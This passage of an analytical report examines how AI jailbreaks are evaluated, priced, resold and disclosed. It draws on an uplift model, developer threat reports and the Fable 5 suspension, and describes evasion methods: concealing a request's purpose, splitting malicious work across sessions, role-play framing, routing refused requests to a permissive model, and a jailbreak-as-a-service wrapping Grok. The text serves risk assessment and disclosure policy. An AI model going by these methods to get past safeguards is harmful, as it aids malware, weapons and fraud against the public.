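Suppose a novice makes 30 requests to an unprotected assistant over 150 hours and then has a 20% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for those 30 requests takes another 50 hours, the novice reaches that 20% chance at hour 200 instead.

Some people will have given up by then. The last main input, f(t), is the distribution of how long people persist, which experts also have to estimate. Expected harm per year is

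R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds before the attacker stops. The developer calculates R for the guarded assistant and subtracts R for a world without it. (The paper's formula for the world without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

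Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

### How much delay deters an attacker

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities combine. Suppose persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 hours, or five full-time weeks, so the share of would-be attackers who will put up with an extra x hours is e^(−x/200). Suppose also that they do all the work of evading the safeguards once, at the start, as they would if they had to find a universal jailbreak. Expected harm then falls by the same factor as the number of attackers, whatever the shape of the success curve. Suppose, too, that expected harm is 100 units a year with an unprotected assistant and 20 units with no assistant.

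| Extra evasion time | Attackers still going | Expected harm | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| 7 hours | 97% | 97 | 77 |
| 100 hours | 61% | 61 | 41 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.7% | 20 | 0 |

AISI's 40-fold increase in expert time, from 10 minutes to seven hours, lowers expected harm here by about 3%, because someone prepared to spend five weeks on a project will usually spend one more day on it. A second 40-fold increase, from seven hours to 280, would reduce expected harm to about 25. The reduction depends on how the added hours compare with the time people are willing to spend, which a ratio between two jailbreak times leaves out.

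The result depends on how long attackers are assumed to persist. If the mean is 20 hours, only 70% would still be trying after a seven-hour delay. But under the same assumption, fewer than 2% of all attackers would work for even 80 hours, or two full-time weeks, and Clymer and colleagues' model is about people who persist for longer than that.

It also matters how often the attacker needs a new jailbreak. If a project needs 50 answers and each requires its own jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop, the delay is 350 hours, and only 17% of those who would otherwise have reached the fiftieth answer get there. A safeguard that can be broken in seven hours may therefore be strong or weak, depending on whether the jailbreak can be reused.

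The last row of the table shows an expected harm of 20 units, the level expected with no assistant at all, instead of the 0.7 that the formula gives. The formula assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long each one takes, but people who would do better without the assistant can ignore it. Using 0.7 would imply that very strong safeguards prevent harm that has nothing to do with AI.

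### Bans and repairs

Account bans would disrupt a test of the other safeguards, because a red team that kept getting banned would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. More generally, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests them separately and then combines the results.

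In the main test, the developer tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by looking for ways around the identity checks and opening new accounts. Some workarounds are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save.

In the example above, suppose the developer bans an attacker five times during a project. If each new account takes five hours to set up, the bans add 25 hours and 88% of attackers continue. If a stolen account takes 10 minutes to obtain, the bans add 50 minutes and 99.6% of attackers continue.

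Stolen accounts seem to be plentiful. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the identity-management company Okta, examines stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, posted on Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data contained thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of API keys, which let software use a service at the owner's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that an operator the company banned in May was back within days. An estimate based only on what honest testers can do would overstate how long bans delay attackers.

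Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. They assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on the project itself. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak may get only a few answers from it before it stops working. A tester, with no project to carry out, could use the same jailbreak to get through the entire list of test requests in an afternoon. To make the test match real use, the developer repairs the safeguards after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

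When jailbreaks are rare, a test may contain too few of them to show whether repairs work. The paper's remedy is to make several variations of each jailbreak found and give each variation to a different tester. The developer can then see how often a repair for the original jailbreak also stops its variations.

### When somebody publishes the jailbreak

The example so far assumes that each attacker must find a way past the safeguards alone. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, later users can get past them with almost no effort. This leak adds more harm when the safeguards were stronger. Added harm rises from 41 to 80 units a year for an assistant with 100 hours of protection, and from zero to 80 for one with 1,000 hours.

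The harm doesn't arrive at once, because people still have to complete their projects. Clymer and colleagues simulate this delay in four steps:

1. The simulation gives each attempt a random starting date.
2. Until the jailbreak appears, each attempt progresses along the slow curve for the guarded assistant.
3. On the day it appears, every attempt moves to the fast curve for the unprotected assistant. A novice who has built up a 5% chance of success continues from the 5% point on the new curve.
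4. The simulation adds up expected successes for each day and converts them into an annual rate. Averaging many runs gives a smooth line.

In the published run, risk rises after the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off at a higher value. It crosses the developer's danger threshold after three months. The authors conclude that fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would be fast enough.

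The three months come from example settings, so they don't predict how long a real developer would have. The paper's pseudo-code also seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would overstate the risk somewhat. A larger problem is the assumption that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. Public access to a working jailbreak could attract people who would never have looked for one, and expected harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

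The delay also depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases to future work. Cybercrime can move that fast. In one set of intrusions that Anthropic investigated, criminals using Claude went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. In another, they used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't attribute these attacks to a leaked jailbreak, but they happened so quickly that a repair several weeks later would have done little to help the victims.

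### Novices and experts

Clymer and colleagues want red team members to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, so that the test errs towards overstating risk, possibly by a lot. If novices need 20 times as long as experts, a jailbreak that takes experts ten minutes would take novices a little over three hours, and 98% of attackers in the example would still be trying by then. A jailbreak that takes experts seven hours would take novices 140 hours, and the share still trying would fall to 50%. The 40-fold gain would then cut expected harm almost in half instead of by 3%. This applies only to novices who have to find their own jailbreak.

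The focus on novices could also make the estimate too low. The safety case includes an explicit claim that the assistant adds no significant risk except by helping novices along one particular path. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such a claim would hold for cyberattacks. It defines efficacy uplift as an attack's probability of success with AI divided by its probability of success without AI. It finds no strong correlation between capability and estimated uplift among attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable groups.

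If AI multiplies every attacker's chance of success by about the same factor, skilled attackers gain more in absolute terms. Doubling a novice's chance from 1% to 2% adds one success per hundred attempts, while doubling an expert group's chance from 20% to 40% adds 20. The figures in that paper come from risk models, however, and apply only if attackers can get access to the AI.

Real cases give some support to both concerns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI. The 2026 report also describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. A safety case about lone novices would cover the ransomware seller but not the espionage group.

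### Switching to a weaker model

The uplift model assumes that an attacker keeps working on the guarded assistant, but an attacker can also switch to a less capable model with weaker safeguards. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining misuse uplift as what a strong, guarded model adds to a weak model without safeguards.

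Suppose that using such a weak model would lead to 50 units of expected harm in the example. Attackers who choose the better option will use the strong model until its safeguards add about 139 hours, at which point its expected harm also falls to 50. Beyond that, they will switch to the weak model, so further safeguards on the strong model prevent no more harm unless somebody also improves the weak model's safeguards.

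Anthropic describes two cases of switching in biology. In one, which it found in May 2026, a researcher outside the United States had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than its best models could have given. The safeguards didn't stop the researcher, but they probably reduced how much Claude helped.

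In the other case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models, evading Anthropic's regional restrictions. Its developers built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, and wrote an automatic check that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. The strength of Anthropic's safeguards determined which company's model answered, so how much harm they prevented depends on how good the other model was.

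These were working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. The cases still show that some users know which requests each model refuses and can choose where to send their requests accordingly.

### Help that remains available

Banning a user doesn't take back the help a model has already given. A weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local AI models, so banning the account interrupted further development but didn't stop the surveillance.

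The uplift model could represent these cases by letting the attacker continue on the unprotected curve after a ban. Ordinary expertise has a similar effect. The Yemeni group already had engineering knowledge and access to hardware, and used Claude in place of software engineers. Such a group would work more slowly without the assistant, but its success curves with and without AI may differ little.

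AI assistance can also help less than Clymer and colleagues assume. Their model includes only an assistant's effect on how long a project takes, but bad advice can ruin the project. In a case relayed by The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, a faction of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

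### Kriminal

Kriminal.ai is the clearest recent case of criminals selling a jailbreak as a product. Its sellers advertise an AI model without restrictions and tell customers on a cybercrime network that it isn't a jailbroken version of someone else's. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported otherwise on August 19, based on findings published the same day by ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes.

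ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* contradicts this using the site's code, which lists xAI's Grok as the main model for all conversations. Kriminal passes customers' messages to Grok with a jailbreak prompt attached and sells the answers. Paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it.

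This is close to the published jailbreak in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, since somebody has already paid to find the method and each customer pays only for a subscription. FAR.AI's $58 search price for Grok 4.5 doesn't matter to a customer who can rent access for less than a quarter of that. If xAI blocks the prompt, the operators have a reason to replace it, so a fix may interrupt the service without ending it.

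Kriminal seems to have needed the jailbreak for at least part of what it sells, such as writing exploits without restrictions. Other services on its price list, including document analysis, may not need one. ThreatDown, which sells protection against cybercrime, doesn't report how often the jailbreak works or how often Grok would have answered the same requests without it.

ThreatDown also identifies no victims. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. Even if those numbers are accurate, they suggest that many customers were trying the service out and few could have used it for a long criminal project.

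NeuralTrust publicly reported its jailbreak of Grok 4 in July 2025. The earliest date ThreatDown gives for Kriminal is ten months later, in May 2026, when a security certificate was issued. But nothing connects the two methods, and the site's code lists versions of Grok 3. When ThreatDown asked the service what it was, the reply was Grok 4, but ThreatDown treats this as suggestive at best.

Criminals had also been selling jailbroken access to Grok before NeuralTrust's report. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a similar tool that an account called keanu posted on the crime forum BreachForums in February 2025, five months before the two-day break of Grok 4.

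### What developers have caught

Developers see misuse that outsiders can't, because they can search their own logs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. PurpleSec's *AI Model Misuse* reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024 and October 2025. These totals don't show how much of the misuse needed a jailbreak.

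The individual cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are more useful for that. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Case | How people dealt with the safeguards | Was a jailbreak needed? | Did a public break come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist attacks on European political groups | Used stolen API keys | Not evident | No known link |
| Rocket guidance software in Yemen | Hid the purpose and divided work between sessions | Yes, in a broad sense | No known link |
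| More than 20 fake dating apps | Gave instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | No | Not relevant |
| Bird flu research | Used older, weaker models | No | Not relevant |
| Copying Claude's reasoning to train a rival model | Tested more than 12,000 requests to find ones that worked | Yes | Attackers ran their own search |

In the dating case, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. No single exchange revealed the fraud, so the safeguards had nothing obvious to block. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak might have been used this way.

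The Yemeni case is harder to classify. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through once the group concealed what the software was for. That is a jailbreak in the usual sense, but it is nothing like the reusable prompts that people post on release day, and a test that times the search for a universal jailbreak would not measure it.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over several sessions. Claude also refused a request for an official report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese police operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In both cases, the attacker overcame or avoided refusals, apparently without needing a published method.

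The closest match to deliberate jailbreak research is the work of a laboratory that was trying to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic hides the model's full reasoning to prevent such copying. The laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This resembles FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks, except that the laboratory had no reason to announce its first success.

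These cases generalise only so far because of how Anthropic selected them. The company calls them its most notable and novel discoveries, not typical misuse. It can also report only what it detected, so the cases leave out people whose jailbreaks left no suspicious traces. The table therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all misuse that needs a jailbreak, but it does show that serious misuse can happen without one.

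### Jailbreak lessons for Boko Haram

Evidence from outside the developers' logs points to more deliberate use of jailbreaks. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They told her the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots to plan attacks and build more powerful explosives, The Decoder reports. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* adds that foreign jihadists trained commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. In one session, about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters learned to prompt and jailbreak the models on laptops the trainers provided.

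In the uplift model, this training works like publication within a closed group. One person does the work of learning a method, and dozens of others then pick it up with little effort. DW reports that researchers saw something similar online, with extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Jailbreaks were evidently useful enough to teach, but they may often have been unnecessary. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* says the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. The security association ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. Some of the other 43% may have produced nothing useful, but if one chatbot refuses a request, an attacker can try another.

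The interviews can't establish whether the trainers learned their methods from public reports. Former members are recalling events from up to three years earlier, and they may not know where a method came from. The training also began in 2023, before most of the models discussed here were released.

### Do faster breaks lead to more misuse?

Claude Fable 5 offers a small test of whether early jailbreaks predict misuse. Pliny claimed a jailbreak within 48 hours. AISI's was faster and better documented. According to Anthropic's model card, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer AI agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models in the period its report covers. Across all seven types of misuse in the report, the only case involving these models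 was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

This is weak evidence against a link. Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by the end of August and was offline for part of June. Attackers could also use cheaper models with looser safeguards. AISI reported its jailbreak to the developer instead of posting it, so criminals would have had to find their own. Anthropic may also be least likely to catch the people who manage to jailbreak a strongly guarded model.

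No published study appears to relate how quickly a model is first jailbroken to its later misuse. Work on jailbreak times, such as the discovery curves of Talokar and colleagues, stops at the first success. Threat reports start with user accounts that developers have already caught, and usually omit when or where the users learned to evade the safeguards.

A useful study of whether fast jailbreaks lead to more misuse would need misuse rates for many models, adjusted for how many people used each one and how hard the developer looked for misuse. It would also need to separate the effect of weak safeguards from that of popularity. A famous model attracts more jailbreakers and more criminals, so it could be broken sooner and misused more even if the early break did not contribute to the misuse.

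## Public breaks as a warning: useful alarms, false alarms and misses

Nobody has measured whether an early break predicts misuse, but governments and developers already act on reports of breaks. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

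### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

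| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the export control order and suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

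The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. A ban by nationality addressed that fear poorly, since it would have left the jailbreak open to any American and kept the models from foreign defenders.

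Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the bypass narrow and said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that other models could do the same. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic lists reproduced the exploit. But if any competent model can find such simple flaws, finding them doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with a difficult target with its safeguards bypassed.

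The only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time was Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. Anthropic had asked for her opinion before the order. She found the bypass easy (Fortune, 2026) but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done what defenders do every day: find a bug, repair it and test the repair. Turning its output into test scripts had also taken several manual steps. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that more than a hundred security experts wanted the order withdrawn. Moussouris said colleagues who signed an open letter to that effect hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures support her argument about defenders but not her account of the bypass.

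She also predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, according to the company, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests it now blocks. If, for example, users sent ten million coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5%, 50,000 more harmless requests a day would go to a weaker model.

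Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the original safeguards on a model the government had forced offline.

### Who raised the alarm

The security company 0DIN blames the order on Pliny's widely shared jailbreak claim from the same week. Anthropic, which was in direct contact with the government, attributes it to Amazon's private report. Pliny's claim may still have made officials more willing to believe that report.

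Amazon's report came from professional researchers rather than public red-teaming, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also raised the issue with US officials, as part of a broader concern about what frontier models can do. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how governments respond to jailbreaks posted publicly on sites such as X.

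It shows that the strength of a reaction can have little to do with how serious the problem is. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were more serious by almost any standard.

| | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal for cyber misuse |
| Number of findings | One known report | At least one universal jailbreak in every round |
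| Timing | Known to the government within three days of release | Before launch |
| Reaction | Export controls and 19 days offline | Repairs, followed by launch |

Timing explains part of the difference. OpenAI could fix the reported jailbreaks before customers had the model, whereas Fable 5 was already in use. OpenAI had also become more cautious. Techzine attributes OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 to the Fable affair, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

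Politics may explain some of the rest. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Willison quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". A government that decides partly on such grounds will sometimes act on minor jailbreaks and ignore major ones.

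### What a public break adds to a suspicion

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days." Many readers would conclude that the safeguards were weak. Bayes' rule shows how far a break should move them towards that conclusion.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model's safeguards are weak. Suppose also that outsiders publicly break 99% of weak models and 90% of strong ones within 48 hours. These numbers are invented, but Davies and his team had broken every model they tested, so a high figure for strong models is reasonable. After a public break, the probability that the safeguards are weak is

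(0.20 × 0.99)/(0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.198/0.918 ≈ 22%.

The break raises the probability that a model has weak safeguards by less than two percentage points. Out of 100 such models, about 92 would have a public break, and 72 of those would have strong safeguards. A government that suspended every model with a public break would therefore be wrong almost four times out of five. Anthropic made a similar complaint, that the standard behind the order would halt all new releases.

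A public break that raises the chance of weak safeguards only from 20% to 22% rarely changes what anyone should do, because it matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between those figures. If a 22% chance justifies taking a model offline, a 20% chance probably did too, and the model should not have gone on sale.

0DIN, a company that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tries them on new models, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. A yes-or-no test would count all three models as broken, although the first had almost 12 times as many working jailbreaks as the last. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum, and a fixed catalogue of attacks favours newer models. Even so, the counts are far more informative than knowing only that at least one attack worked.

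### Breaks that carry more information

A type of public break is a more useful alarm if it happens much more often to weak models than to strong ones. The most informative break would be a universal jailbreak that uses a method the developer didn't know and works in a domain the developer has tried hard to protect.

Even well-defended models have narrow jailbreaks. One that produces a petrol bomb recipe mostly reflects the developer's choice not to prioritise blocking it, whereas a universal jailbreak that gets past the biology safeguards means the developer's best defences have failed.

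Whether the method is new also matters. If an old attack still works, that suggests the developer has been slow to fix a known weakness. A new attack exposes a gap that testing before release missed, and the developer can't start closing it until somebody reports it.

Suppose outsiders publish a break of this kind within a month of release for 30% of weak models and 3% of strong ones. The prior chance that a model is weak is still 20%.

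| Alarm | Weak models flagged, out of 20 | Strong models flagged, out of 80 | Chance that a flagged model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any public break within 48 hours | 19.8 | 72 | 22% |
| A new universal break in a protected domain within a month | 6 | 2.4 | 71% |

The stricter alarm is usually right when it goes off, but it misses 14 of the 20 weak models. It also takes longer, because someone has to test the method on many requests before calling it universal. Regulators could use both alarms, treating any early break as a reason to run a proper test and reserving suspension for breaks that the test confirms.

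Amazon's report had some of these features. It concerned cybersecurity, which Anthropic had tried hard to protect, and the existing classifier evidently didn't stop the technique. But nobody showed that the technique was universal, and weaker models could provide what it unlocked.

### What alarms have fixed, and how fast

A break can lead to useful repairs even when it is weak evidence about overall safety. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to warn government faster. It also opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can use the programme without a non-disclosure agreement, publish findings once the timing is agreed with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies, though it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is so much more open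 than Anthropic's programme for biological and other mass-casualty weapons.

Few public records allow anyone to measure how long a repair takes after a report.

| Report | Known outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon on Fable 5, by June 12, 2026 | New classifier announced June 30 | 18 days or slightly more |
| Four private teams on GPT-5.6, from June 3, 2026 | OpenAI says it addressed every finding before launch | At most about five weeks |
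| Mindgard on two Kimi models, July 27, 2026 | Moonshot had begun a review by around the start of October | Over two months, with no fix reported |
| Barton-Cooper on an xAI model, October 2025 | Only an automated reply by August 2026 | At least nine months without a substantive answer |

The 18 days run from the government's order because the date Amazon first told Anthropic isn't public. The last two rows are censored in the statistical sense, so they don't show when, or whether, a fix came. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling Barton-Cooper, who had sent redacted evidence of detailed help with a chemical weapon. The sample is also tiny, and the fastest repair followed an order that took the company's best product off the market.

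A company's statement that it has fixed a jailbreak also needs checking. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the account of a researcher who described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked his reports "resolved", but when he retried one a few days before the company's stock market listing, the same prompts still worked. This is one person's account, and the requests he describes include petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which developers guard less closely than biology. But if he is right, a company can mark a jailbreak "resolved" long before it has a working fix.

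Disclosure deadlines for software flaws offer a standard for judging how quickly jailbreaks are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days, down from 90, before it publishes serious flaws that Claude finds in their software. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 would probably have met its 30-day limit, but these rules don't cover jailbreaks, so no comparable deadline applies to reports about Claude.

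### A month to react

Clymer and colleagues' figure of one month for bringing risk back down belongs to a response policy. When the developer's forecast of the risk crosses the danger threshold, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk itself gets there. The policy works only if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the risk is too high.

In their simulated leak, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer can take up to two months to notice.

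How a jailbreak becomes known affects both sides of this inequality. A public post cuts the time to notice to almost zero, but it also gives everyone the method, so the risk starts to rise. A private report informs the developer just as soon, and the risk need not rise unless someone else finds the method. The worst case is a jailbreak that circulates among criminals, because the risk rises before the developer knows about it.

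The Fable 5 episode suggests that a month is too long to take to cut off access, but about right for a repair. Anthropic cut off access on the day it received the order, but took 18 days to announce a repair. A developer can therefore stop the harm quickly if it is willing to cut off its customers while it works on a repair. Anthropic now says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in use against power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

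Google is more pessimistic about repairs. It has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is one reason it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The new Fable 5 classifier is evidence for their view, but only for one narrow technique. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol like the ones OpenAI had repaired, so a quick repair may leave much of the class unblocked.

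### Jailbreaks saved for a stronger model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) argues that attackers may be saving their best methods for future models, which will be more useful to them. If so, today's safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers have not revealed their best attacks.

The essay sets out the choice in a simple model. Waiting is risky because someone else may find the jailbreak and report it, or it may not work on the next model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Waiting also pays, because models improve. Let τ be the time in which their capability doubles, and suppose that each doubling adds as much value as using the jailbreak today would bring. The expected value of waiting for time t is then

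U(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

t = h/ln 2 − τ,

or zero if the result is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
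|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

The essay's figure for the median life of a secret software exploit is five years. A jailbreak is unlikely to last that long, since it would have to survive many new models, each with new safeguards. In the more realistic rows, an attacker gains less by waiting. With a six-month half-life, the average gain is about 20%, and the attacker has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

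Impatience shortens the best wait. Suppose a criminal needs money soon and values a future payment half as much for every six months of delay. Combined with a 12-month half-life, this is equivalent to a four-month half-life, and the best wait falls from 13 months to about six weeks. A well-funded state agency could wait longer, and the essay calls it reasonably likely that some such groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though it offers no direct evidence.

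Saving a jailbreak also makes sense only if it would be hard to replace. Attackers don't need to hoard one for a model like Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks at $58 each. Universal jailbreaks for the best-defended models are scarce and valuable, so attackers have the most reason to keep those secret. The public record is therefore least reliable for these models, and a lack of reported jailbreaks can make them look safer than they are.

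Developers can make waiting less attractive by shortening the half-life. In this model, an attacker gains nothing by waiting if the half-life is below about three months. Quick repairs alone aren't enough, because a developer can't repair a jailbreak that nobody has used or reported. Someone else has to find the same method first, which is a reason to run bounties and expert tests all year.

### Reports that never reach the developer

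Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a method, no acknowledgement and no way to follow up.

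Participants in bounties for jailbreaks that enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse have to keep their findings secret. If someone finds a method that works on several companies' models, it seems unclear whether they are allowed to tell the other companies, so the most dangerous jailbreaks may be reported to only one of the developers that need to fix them.

One argument for this secrecy is that a method for getting help with biological weapons could still work on other models after one company has blocked it, and published details would help attackers try. But publishing many software flaws carries the same risk, because they remain on unrepaired computers long afterward. Security researchers handle this by keeping flaws secret for a limited period, during which they can still tell other affected companies privately. Anthropic accepts that approach when it finds flaws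 in other people's software.

Some companies may prefer not to hear about their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of those risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. That fear might explain xAI's silence about the October 2025 report, but so might an understaffed safety team, and there isn't enough public information to tell which it was.

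Gleave and his co-authors want developers to publish their grading criteria, keep reporting channels open all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline for disclosure. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that centre's process. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so it could benefit if outside testing played a larger role. The clearinghouse would still fill a gap by publishing how often each model is jailbroken, how severely, and how long repairs take.

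### How to interpret silence

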